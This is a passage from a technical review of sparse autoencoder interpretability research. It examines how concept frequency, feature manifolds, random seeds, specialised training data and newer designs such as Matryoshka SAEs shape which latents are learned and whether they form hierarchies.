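If α = 0.5, the cut-off frequency, below which concepts get no latent, is proportional to N^−1.5. Doubling the dictionary size lowers the cut-off by a factor of about 2.8, while the removable loss falls by a factor of only about 1.4. Lowering the cut-off tenfold takes about 4.6 times as many latents.

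The Sonnet results fit an α close to zero better than α = 0.5. Between the smallest and the largest dictionary, the number of live latents rose about 12-fold. With α = 0.5, the cut-off should have fallen about 40-fold, but it fell about 12-fold, in line with 1/N. An α close to zero corresponds roughly to Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. Templeton and colleagues speculated that this law might explain their result.

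The model also leaves out strength, which can outweigh frequency. With a vector of length a_i and a penalty of λ per active latent, the saving becomes p_i·(a_i² − λ), so a concept with a_i² below λ never gets a latent, however common it is. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes synthetic data in which one group of concepts is present in 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and another in 20% of samples with a typical strength of 0.2. Each of the rarer concepts accounts for 2.5 times as much squared length on average (0.02 against 0.008). According to the paper, such rare, strong concepts should take most of the places under BatchTopK.

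The allocation model doesn't represent parent-child relations. It would list "dog" and "corgi" as separate concepts, just as it would "dog" and "teapot", and whether they occur together doesn't affect the sum. Since a parent is at least as common as its child, "dog" would get its latent first and keep it when "corgi" got one later. This hierarchy-like result follows from the assumption that concepts are perpendicular and independent, which rules out the vanishing parent described in the previous section. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates their assumptions and set it aside for convenience. Their model is therefore relevant to which concepts an SAE learns, but it can't support the claim that frequency produces parent-child relations.

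### A common concept that takes most of the latents

Concepts that need more than one direction are an important exception to the model's account of which concepts an SAE learns. For example, a language model might place the months of the year around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, each latent learned to fire on one arc. Going from 4 latents to 8 and then 24 made the arcs shorter and the loss slightly lower, so extra latents were still useful when the SAE already had latents covering the circle.

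In this model, the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is small, each added latent reduces the loss only a little, but adding more keeps reducing it almost indefinitely. In one simulation, the most frequent concept was a manifold of this kind, all the others were discrete, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

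A rough calculation with β = 0.05 shows why. Set the manifold's frequency to 1. The 97-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about β·n^−(1+β), or 2 × 10^−10. A first latent for the three-millionth discrete concept reduces it by that concept's whole frequency, (3 × 10^6)^−1.5, which is also about 2 × 10^−10. Representing new concepts reduces the loss more up to that point, after which adding latents to the manifold does.

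If the manifold were a discrete concept with the same frequency, the SAE would find 100 million concepts. The frequencies are identical in the two cases, so the difference comes from the shape of one concept. Frequency also affects the outcome, since a rare manifold would take fewer latents.

It is uncertain whether this happens in real SAEs. When every concept is a manifold, the outcome depends on whether β is smaller than α, and neither value is well known. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, firing frequency fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they estimated α at about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because their formula makes the slope −(1 + α), which would put α between about −0.43 and −0.26. Firing rates are also a poor guide to concept frequencies, partly because of absorption.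 They made another estimate from the rate at which language models improve with size, which gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, but they call it "highly speculative".

The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of six- to eight-dimensional spheres, where every point has the same strength. When strength varied, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

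The 1/N threshold in Sonnet doesn't settle the question either, because it fits two explanations. Concept frequencies may roughly follow Zipf's law, with one latent for each concept, or they may fall off more steeply, with many latents for each common concept. The second explanation fits because the cut-off frequency falls as N^−(1+β) instead of N^−(1+α) when β is smaller than α, so a β close to zero gives a threshold of about 1/N whatever α is.

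In Sonnet, the dictionary with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven more specific ones, although it still lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs. The largest dictionary may have refined a common concept instead of learning rarer ones. Another possibility is that places like Alcatraz and the Presidio, which nearby latents represented, may appear in the training text more often than the missing boroughs. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often each of the eleven concepts appears in that text.

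### The same data with a different random seed

SAE training starts from random weights. If concept frequencies alone determined what an SAE learns, the starting weights shouldn't matter, and two runs on the same data should end with the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

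The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were. When the researchers trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

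Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, often not in English, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. So the other SAE seems to have had no close equivalent of the first latent.

Every concept and combination of concepts had the same frequency in both runs, so a strict frequency-only account can't explain the differences between them. Its defenders can reasonably reply that many concepts near the cut-off are almost equally useful. In the allocation model with α = 0.5, a concept 10% further down the ranking saves only 13% less. Chance could easily decide which of these concepts are learned, while frequency still determines how likely each one is to be learned. If so, the two runs should agree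 on common latents but not on rare ones.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on another part of Pythia 160M, paired latents across independent runs, and grouped the pairs by how often their latents fire.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 ± 0.280 |
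| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 ± 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 ± 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 ± 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 ± 0.087 |

Average similarity rises steadily with firing rate, but the spread within each group is wide. In the second row, one standard deviation is larger than the gap between that row's average and the last row's. A latent's firing rate therefore only weakly predicts whether it will appear in another run.

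Paulo and Belrose report that all nine SAEs shared the latents that fire most often, and that the latents that fire least often appeared in only one SAE. Between these extremes, however, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones, and overall the firing rate seemed to fall as agreement between the SAEs rose. This doesn't fit the idea that chance decides only which concepts get the last few latents.

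The two studies also report different levels of agreement. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80, with 83% of pairs above 0.58. But they compared only decoder directions, used half as many latents, and chose the settings that gave the most agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows, rises with longer training, and is higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Each of these factors can change while the frequencies stay the same.

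Two training runs could learn different latents that still form the same sort of hierarchy. For example, each might have a general dog latent with several breeds under it, but differ in which breeds. Measures that match single latents would miss this similarity. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They clustered the decoder directions from one run, assigned the directions from other runs to the same clusters, and measured whether large clusters stayed large. The rank correlation between cluster sizes, where 1 means the same order, was 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.95 for a method of their own. So in one common design, even the cluster sizes depended heavily on the seed, although the images and concept frequencies were identical. Clusters record only which directions are similar, so parent-child relationships could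 still recur more reliably than this.

The seed results rule out the idea that concept frequencies fully determine the dictionary. Frequencies could still determine each concept's chance of getting a latent, and this fits the smooth curve in Sonnet better than a sharp cut-off would.

### Experiments that control frequency

Common and rare concepts in natural text differ in many ways besides frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers can generate activations from known concepts, choose how often each one occurs, and check whether the autoencoder recovers it.

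Choi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind. They gave 3,072 to 12,288 concepts random directions in a 768-dimensional space and combined about 60 of them in each input. They varied the concepts' frequencies from all equal to inversely proportional to rank, as in Zipf's law. They then trained six SAE designs with five passes over a million inputs.

Recovery generally got worse as the frequencies became more unequal, which supports the frequency account. But it also collapsed in some cases where all concepts were equally common. For TopK SAEs, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.98 with about 3,000 concepts, 0.81 with 6,000, 0.23 with 9,000 and 0.18 with 12,000. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.15, so the SAE with 12,000 concepts had learned almost nothing. Each input still contained 60 concepts, so each concept was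 a quarter as common as in the 3,000-concept case. Even so, each appeared in nearly 5,000 of the million inputs.

The researchers' own method, ConSDL, recovered nearly all the concepts in every setting, including the most unequal ones, so there was enough data to learn them. A standard SAE computes all its activations in a single pass through the encoder. ConSDL has no encoder and searches for the best sparse combination of latents separately for each input. It also corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes and discourages very similar directions among latents that fire together. In these synthetic data, the concepts that standard SAEs missed were therefore learnable, but their rarity made them hard for that kind of SAE to learn.

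The encoder causes part of the difficulty. Choi and colleagues held the learned directions fixed and recomputed the activations by search. For the ReLU SAE with 3,000 equally common concepts, the correlation with the true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98. The search barely helped where the learned directions were wrong.

The method also changed how finely dictionaries for CLIP divided the same images. ConSDL had one latent for golden retrievers in the smaller dictionary and six related latents in one four times as large, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Although retrievers were equally common for all three methods, ReLU and TopK SAEs kept practically the same retriever latent at both sizes. This is a single chosen example, but ConSDL also had more one-to-many matches across all four models studied.

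*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares constant and variable frequencies more directly, using 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly the right size. When all concepts were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations. When frequencies varied, all four designs captured only the most frequent concepts. Frequency thus strongly affected which concepts the SAEs learned, but design also mattered, since only TopK did well when frequencies were equal. TopK failed in the larger tests by Choi and colleagues, so these results also depend on the details of the synthetic data.

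Song and colleagues gave an SAE only 80 latents for 800 concepts, which they had divided into ten groups of 80. Each input drew eight concepts from a single group, and the most common group was ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. That works out at about 38 latents for the most common group, 14 for the next and 1 or 2 for the rarest.

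Common groups clearly did better, and since they differed from the others only in frequency, frequency was the cause. But the allocation model for discrete concepts predicts that all 80 latents should have gone to the most common group, because every concept in it is more frequent than any concept outside it. The measured shares may be too even, because the matching procedure assigns every latent to some concept even when the fit is poor. Still, the result looks more like a strong bias towards frequent concepts than strict selection by frequency.

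Higher frequency can also make concepts harder to learn. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs generally fail to recover all the concepts in synthetic data unless those concepts are extremely sparse, meaning that very few are active at once. A concept competes better for a latent when it is more common relative to the others, but if all concepts become more common, each input contains more of them and they are harder to separate.

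### Resampling real activations

Another approach is to train SAEs on different subsets of real activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in a stream of 500 million tokens with SAEs trained on the whole stream. A random selection reduces the number of examples of each concept but leaves the concept's share of the data unchanged on average. A concept that appears once per million tokens has about 500 examples in the full stream and about 5 in a 1% sample.

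For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the full-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the full-data level much earlier. This suggests that the number of examples of a concept matters as well as its share of the data, as Templeton and colleagues assumed when they estimated that the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of latents. But the 29% shouldn't be compared with 100%, because two SAEs trained on all the data with different seeds wouldn't match completely either. In tests by Paulo and Belrose, such pairs shared only 30% to 42% of their latents.

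Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which does change the shares. It repeatedly picks the activation most distant from those already chosen, so it thins out crowded regions and keeps unusual activations. SAEs trained on this selection reconstructed the model's behaviour less well than SAEs trained on the same number of randomly selected activations. However, their latents scored as easier to describe in 79% of comparisons. Neither selection was consistently better on feature absorption.

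The absorption result is the most relevant to hierarchy. Substantially changing the make-up of the data didn't reliably raise or lower absorption. The test is imprecise, because farthest-point sampling changes the frequencies of thousands of concepts at once and favours activations with large values, so activation strength changes along with frequency. The effects of these changes on absorption could also cancel out.

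A more precise experiment would make a parent concept more common while keeping each child's share of the parent's occurrences fixed, and then measure activation coverage. None of these studies does that, and the toy model of absorption in the previous section kept each concept's frequency fixed.

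## What changes when the autoencoder is trained on specialised data?

Training an SAE on text from a single field changes the frequencies of many concepts at once, and the changes can be calculated. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a corpus, and a rare disease mentioned only in medical text appears once in every 10 million tokens. In the medical text alone, it appears once in every 100,000 tokens. Training an SAE only on that text therefore makes the disease 100 times as frequent in the training data, without changing the studied model or the SAE's design.

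More generally, let p be a concept's frequency in the whole corpus, s the share of its occurrences that fall within the domain, and q the domain's share of the corpus. The concept's frequency within the domain is then

p · s / q

Some invented figures for a domain with q = 1% show the main cases:

| Concept | Frequency in the corpus | Share of occurrences in medical text | Frequency in medical text |
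|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Common disease | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The word "often" | 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Computer code | 1 in 50 | 0% | never |

Both diseases become 100 times as frequent, so their order stays the same, as does the order of all concepts that occur only in the domain. But the common disease is now more frequent than "often", and code no longer appears in the data. If an SAE represents the concepts above some cut-off frequency, a specialised SAE should represent the same medical concepts as a general-purpose one, plus rarer ones. By the rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the cut-off was slightly below one over the number of live latents, a general-purpose SAE would need about 100 times as many latents to represent them all.

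Training on specialised data raises a concept's share of the data, but not necessarily the number of examples. About 490 mentions of the rare disease occur in 49 million medical tokens, about as many as in 4.9 billion tokens of the full corpus.

Training only on medical text doesn't change how often a child concept occurs given its parent if both occur only in medical text, as "pneumonia" and "lung disease" might. The frequency can change if the parent also occurs in other text. For example, X-rays might account for 1% of all references to images but 40% of those in medical text.

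Suppose the family in the earlier example, a parent with five children, appears in 10% of medical text and nowhere else. When the autoencoder is trained on medical text, the family's first latent removes 0.12 of squared error and each of the next four removes 0.02. On the full corpus, these figures are 0.0012 and 0.0002. An unrelated concept of length 1 that appears in 1% of both medical and other text removes 0.01 in either case. Its latent therefore ranks ahead of the whole family on the full corpus but behind all five of the family's latents on medical text.

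Specialised data gives the family more latents, but the best arrangement for a given number of latents stays the same because the sparsity penalty on the family changes by the same factor as the error. Specialised data therefore affects the family much as a larger dictionary would. With five latents, the best solution in this example has no parent latent. If this carries over to real SAEs, specialised training should produce finer medical latents and could worsen absorption among them.

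### Medical exam questions

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) are more hopeful in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, where they argue that training on one domain frees latents for that domain's concepts and reduces both splitting and absorption. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and compared them with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs. Their data consisted of about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the questions came from a single collection of medical entrance exams.

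At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope did. Inserting their reconstructions into the language model also harmed its predictions less. An advantage of this kind is to be expected, since latents for computer code or French poetry are little help in reconstructing the activations for a question about kidney function.

It is less clear how much of the advantage would remain on new text. The paper describes no held-out split. The SAEs trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, and a later test of what the latents mean used 49 million tokens from the same dataset. Training made only about one pass through the data, so the SAEs had little chance to memorise individual questions, but they could still have adapted to the style of the collection.

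O'Neill and colleagues joined each question, its options, the answer and any explanation into one string with a uniform structure, so that the SAEs would need few latents for layout. Because of that uniformity, an SAE trained on thousands of these strings should reconstruct another one well, however little it has learned about medicine. A fairer test would use hospital notes or medical textbooks, or would include the same number of non-medical exam questions in the general-purpose SAE's training data.

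Besides changing how often concepts appear, switching to medical text may change how many are present at once and how strongly the studied model represents them, and both affect the loss. The token budget probably put the medical SAEs at a disadvantage, since 49 million tokens is very little for the field; the SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* trained on 8 billion activation samples. Their advantage therefore can't come from having seen more text overall.

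The contrast in what the latents respond to is more striking than the reconstruction scores. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples of text on which it fired. They then tested whether a model could use the description to tell which other texts would make the latent fire. These are some of the descriptions they chose to list, with F1 scores for the predictions:

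| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The medical latents are more specific than the Gemma Scope ones, but they aren't easier to predict. Average F1 is about 0.95 for both full lists, which contain ten medical latents and nine from Gemma Scope. Some of the medical latents aren't specifically about medicine. One responds to negation, another to words that introduce exceptions, and a third to "lapse", which in the examples fires on "prolapse" of a heart valve and of the uterus. General concepts like negation are as common in medical text as elsewhere, so one would expect there to still be latents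 for them.

The comparison also seems to involve SAEs of different sizes, with about 65,000 latents for the medical one and 32,000 for Gemma Scope. Doubling the dictionary would produce some finer latents by itself. Specific latents alone don't make a hierarchy, which would also need a more general latent, say for bone injuries, with high coverage of the femur latent. O'Neill and colleagues measured neither this coverage nor absorption, though they reasonably point out that the standard absorption test, based on first letters, is not much use for medical concepts. Their claim that specialised training reduces absorption therefore has no direct support, and the argument from the loss supports the opposite conclusion.

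O'Neill and colleagues also studied the SAEs' errors. If a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the original activation, the error probably contains directions that the SAE could have learned but didn't. Linear maps predicted the medical SAEs' errors less well than Gemma Scope's, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer such directions. The researchers conclude that the remaining error is small and mostly nonlinear. But the share of variance still unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction was higher for the medical SAEs. By that measure, their nonlinear error was larger than Gemma Scope's, even though their total error was smaller.

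### Do medical latents keep their meaning in other medical text?

A study of medical search engines gives some idea of how much the test text matters. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs on vectors that represent whole passages and queries. The training collection, CURE, contains 244,600 texts from the biomedical literature. The SAEs had to match each query to relevant passages as well as reconstruct the vectors, so the loss differs from the standard one. The study had no general-purpose SAE for comparison, so it is not a replication of the work on exam questions.

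A language model wrote descriptions of the latents using only passages from CURE, and another model instance used the descriptions to predict when the latents would fire on other texts. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded from this test the passages used to write each description and all other passages from the same articles. For one of the SAEs, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical datasets.

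The drop occurred even though all six datasets are medical. Some of it may come from differences in subject, since one dataset covers nutrition and another bioinformatics. Style may also contribute, because three of the datasets combine questions from online forums with web pages and Wikipedia articles. The descriptions still worked better than chance on every dataset. The latents seem to represent medical concepts partly as they appear in CURE, so scores on the training collection overstate how well a specialised SAE has learned the field.

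### Selecting text from the same corpus

The simplest case of data dependence is a concept that the training text hardly contains. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs trained on pretraining text had no latents for refusal (a chat model declining a request), but SAEs trained on chat data had them. This doesn't favour the frequency-only account over its rivals, because any theory of SAEs would predict that an SAE needs examples of a concept to learn it, and because chat data also differs from web pages in format.

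Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, came closer to changing frequency alone. They started with a general-purpose SAE for Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. The SAE had 16,384 latents and had been trained on web pages from OpenWebText. They searched OpenWebText for text similar to a 9,200-token sample of physics papers, then fine-tuned the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same SAE on all of OpenWebText.

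This is a better control than Gemma Scope because both SAEs started from the same weights and were trained on text from the same source, differing mainly in how much of that text concerned physics. They were trained on web pages but tested on physics papers, so adapting to the layout of web pages would not have helped much.

Muhamed and colleagues tried several ways of selecting text for fine-tuning the SAE. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the sample, and dense retrieval compares vectors that represent their meaning. A third method re-ranks the results by how similarly they would change the SAE's weights. On 4.8 million tokens of physics papers, every method did better, on average over three training runs, than fine-tuning on the whole corpus. Dense retrieval did better than keyword search, and re-ranking gave a small further improvement.

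Muhamed and colleagues also tested the SAEs on physics instructions and answers, which have a different format from papers. The keyword method did poorly on these, and so did training repeatedly on the small sample of papers, although that had improved the results on papers. The researchers suspect that such an SAE learns the template of the text along with its concepts. The medical exam questions carried the same risk, but the researchers could detect it here.

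The researchers tested whether the SAE had learned rarer concepts by looking at which tokens each latent makes the language model more likely to produce. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights gives a score for every token, and they kept the top ten for each latent. They grouped the tokens in the physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared in at least one latent's top ten. At an L0 of about 100, the SAE trained on retrieved text covered far more of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms.

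This result supports the prediction that changing concept frequencies changes which concepts an SAE learns. The evidence about the concepts themselves is only indirect, because a latent that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily fire whenever that word's concept is present. The result also doesn't show whether a latent for a rare physics term belongs under a more general physics latent.

Fine-tuning kept some latents and replaced others. In both the original and the specialised SAE, latent 0 responded to the token "0" in scientific references. Latent 7 changed from punctuation in technical writing to the word "by" before a variable or label. Latent 8 changed from words in or after noun phrases to digits, especially "4". Muhamed and colleagues describe only six latents in both SAEs, but latent 8 is enough to show that specialised training doesn't always turn a general latent into a special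 case of itself, since digits aren't a kind of noun phrase.

Specialisation also did not make the latents easier to describe. With the standard loss, descriptions of the physics SAE's latents were no better at predicting when the latents fired than descriptions for the SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that finer latents are harder to put into words.

The researchers also tested the SAEs on a practical task, stopping a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, removed the latents most responsible for its reliance on gender, and tested it on men and women in both professions. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with the general-purpose SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on text similar to five of the biographies. Retraining the classifier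 afterwards nearly closed the gap, raising the figures to 89.0% and 89.5%.

A variant of this experiment kept only 4,096 of the SAEs' 32,768 latents. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6% without further training and 78.8% after fine-tuning on the selected text, slightly higher than with the full general-purpose SAEs. Deleting seven-eighths of the latents damages an SAE, and fine-tuning on any text would have repaired some of that damage. To test whether specialised data can replace a larger dictionary, the experiment needed a small SAE fine-tuned on general text as a control.

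### Giving hard examples more weight

Even within physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and an average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried another approach, a tilted loss, which leaves the data unchanged and gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. If L_1 to L_N are the ordinary losses on a batch of N examples, the tilted loss is

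(1/t) · log[ (e^(t·L_1) + e^(t·L_2) + … + e^(t·L_N)) / N ]

When t is close to zero, this is almost the average loss. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In training, example i has a weight proportional to e^(t·L_i). Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 1. The tenth example has 10% of the weight under the average, but about 91% with t = 5. For physics, Muhamed and colleagues set t to 500 or to a billion, so that the examples with the largest losses in each batch dominated.

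The first test of the tilted loss used a very small language model for children's stories and SAEs with only 64 latents. Compared with the standard loss, the tilted loss gave a slightly higher average error but a lower maximum, and it reduced the error on rare tokens. A language model also rated the variety of text that each latent's description could cover. By this rating, the tilted SAE had more latents with very broad descriptions and more with very narrow ones than the standard SAE.

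The stories were the same for both SAEs, so concept frequencies can't explain the difference. This is evidence against the prediction that changing an SAE's design has no effect when the data stay fixed, at least on which concepts it learns and how specific they are. It is unknown whether the broad latents fired along with the narrow ones.

A defender of the frequency-only account could point out that the tilted loss effectively changes how often each example appears. Giving one example 91% of the weight has the same effect on a training step as filling 91% of the batch with copies of it. But these effective frequencies differ from those in the data, because they depend on the loss and on how well the SAE reconstructs each example at that moment. An example can also be hard to reconstruct for reasons other than rarity, such as an unusually long activation vector.

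On physics text, tilted SAEs devoted a larger share of their token coverage to rare tokens than SAEs fine-tuned with the standard loss. The curves for this all end at 100%, so they don't show whether the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens in absolute terms. Descriptions of the tilted SAEs' latents also better predicted when the latents would fire. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to broader latents, which are easier to describe. However, the tilted SAEs matched the others' reconstruction quality only at an L0 between about 85 and 100.

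### Larger dictionaries on narrow data

If specialised data has a similar effect to a larger dictionary, combining the two might make that effect too strong. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence from images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained separate SAEs on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. The SAEs came in four designs, had between 128 and 4,096 latents, and took vectors from CLIP and another image model as input.

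People had already labelled both sets of images. For each label, such as a striped belly, Klotz and colleagues looked for up to three latents that together fired on the images with that label and no others. A larger dictionary is more likely to match a label by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

On the bird photographs, BatchTopK SAEs scored best with 512 latents and Matryoshka SAEs with 256, and larger versions did worse. On the everyday scenes, neither design peaked and then declined. TopK SAEs kept improving on the birds until 2,048 latents, and JumpReLU SAEs were still improving at 4,096. These scores are hard to interpret on their own because each is the difference between a trained and an untrained SAE. The untrained SAE's score rises with size, so the difference can fall even if the trained SAE's matches are as good as before.

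A second test doesn't have this problem. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid breast and then a spotted one. From the first picture to the second, the latents matched to "spotted breast" should switch on and those matched to "solid breast" should switch off. For TopK SAEs on birds, scores on this test peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply, although the matches with the labels were still improving. On the everyday scenes, scores for three of the four designs fell at the largest sizes.

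The images were the same at every SAE size, so the attribute frequencies were too. An SAE that kept its old latents and added rarer ones should have responded to a spotted breast as well as before. The decline fits both splitting, in which the attribute is spread over more latents than the three allowed, and absorption. Klotz and colleagues didn't test which was responsible.

Two designs peaked early on birds but not on everyday scenes. Narrow data may make SAEs reach this point sooner, but the difference could also come from the labels. The bird labels describe the colour, shape and pattern of body parts, while the scene labels name whole objects, which Klotz and colleagues think were easier to match because they are fewer and more distinct. Separating the two explanations would require using the same bird labels to test an SAE trained on all kinds of images.

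### Feature families in scientific abstracts

Of the studies in this section, only *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured parent-child relations among an SAE's latents. The team trained TopK SAEs on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and, separately, on 153,000 computer science abstracts. An OpenAI model had turned each abstract into a single vector, so one input could contain many concepts, unlike the activation vector at a single token.

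They looked for what they call feature families, groups of latents with one general parent and several more specific children. The procedure has five steps:

1. Keep only latents whose descriptions predict their firing well.
2. For each pair, divide the number of abstracts on which both fire by the number on which one of them fires. This is the same ratio as activation coverage. Drop links below 0.1.
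3. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often, and follow the links down from the top to collect the families.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, up to three rounds in total, to find smaller families.

In one computed example of such a structure, each child fires with the parent but rarely with its siblings. To measure this pattern, O'Neill and colleagues divided the average number of times a parent and child fired together by the average for two siblings. The table gives the median ratio across families, along with the share of latents that belonged to a family with a reliable description.

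| Abstracts | Active latents | Dictionary size | Parent-child ratio | Latents in a clear family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 16 | 3,072 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Computer science | 32 | 6,144 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Computer science | 64 | 9,216 | 1.22 | 41% |

The astronomy results look hierarchical, since children in the smallest SAE fired with their parent about eleven times as often as with each other. In the largest computer-science SAE, the ratio was 1.22, so siblings fired together almost as often as parent and child. Yet this SAE had the largest share of latents in clear families, so a latent can evidently belong to a recognisable family of topics without firing as a child in a hierarchy would.

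Much of the apparent hierarchy comes from the procedure. The third step removes loops, so the result is tree-shaped whatever the data look like. The fourth step makes the more frequent latent the parent, so the higher frequency of parents is not evidence that frequency produces hierarchy.

The ratio has a similar weakness. Suppose a parent latent fires on 10% of abstracts and each of its children on 1%, all independently. Parent and child then fire together on 0.1% of abstracts and two children on 0.01%, so the ratio is 10 even though the latents are unrelated. Interpreting the astronomy figure requires knowing how much more often the parents fired than their children.

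The minimum coverage of 0.1 gives some protection against chance pairings. In the smallest SAEs, an average latent fires on 16/3,072 of the abstracts, or about 0.5%, so 10% coverage is about 20 times what chance would produce. But a latent that fires on 10% of all abstracts would pass by chance. The threshold is also far too low to establish a parent-child relation by itself, since a true parent should fire on nearly all of its child's inputs. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how many pairs came close to that level.

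Despite these reservations, the families are some evidence that a standard SAE can have general and specific latents that fire together. Absorption should make this difficult, but a cap of 16 to 64 active latents per abstract may be high enough to avoid it, as Peng and colleagues argued for other SAEs trained on whole texts.

The medical search SAEs provide a small example of the same thing. One latent responds to kidney stones, and Bouchacourt and Brison describe another, for kidney disease, as broader. On a query about kidney stones and quality of life, the kidney-stone latent fired at 0.502 and the kidney-disease latent at 0.255. On a highly relevant passage about stones, they fired at 0.486 and 0.078. The kidney-disease latent was active on both texts but only barely on the passage, which resembles the partial absorption in toy models. Two texts can't show whether this is typical, and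 the extra matching loss may have affected the result.

O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare their SAEs with a general-purpose one, so their results don't show that specialised data creates families. One way to test this would be to train two SAEs of the same size and L0, one on astronomy abstracts and one on abstracts from every field, and test both on new astronomy abstracts. If frequency only determines how rare a concept an SAE can learn, the specialised SAE should have more child latents, and its parent latents should cover their children as well as those in the general SAE do. If the sparsity argument is right, the specialised SAE's general astronomy latents should more often fail to fire on text they should cover.

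## How do newer designs build a hierarchy in?

Specialised training data changes how often concepts occur, while the SAE's loss and encoder stay the same. Several research groups have instead kept ordinary data and redesigned the SAE so that general latents survive alongside specific ones. Their experiments bear on the third prediction of the frequency-only account, that changing the design does not change the hierarchy when the data is fixed.

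### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and divides them into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all these reconstructions:

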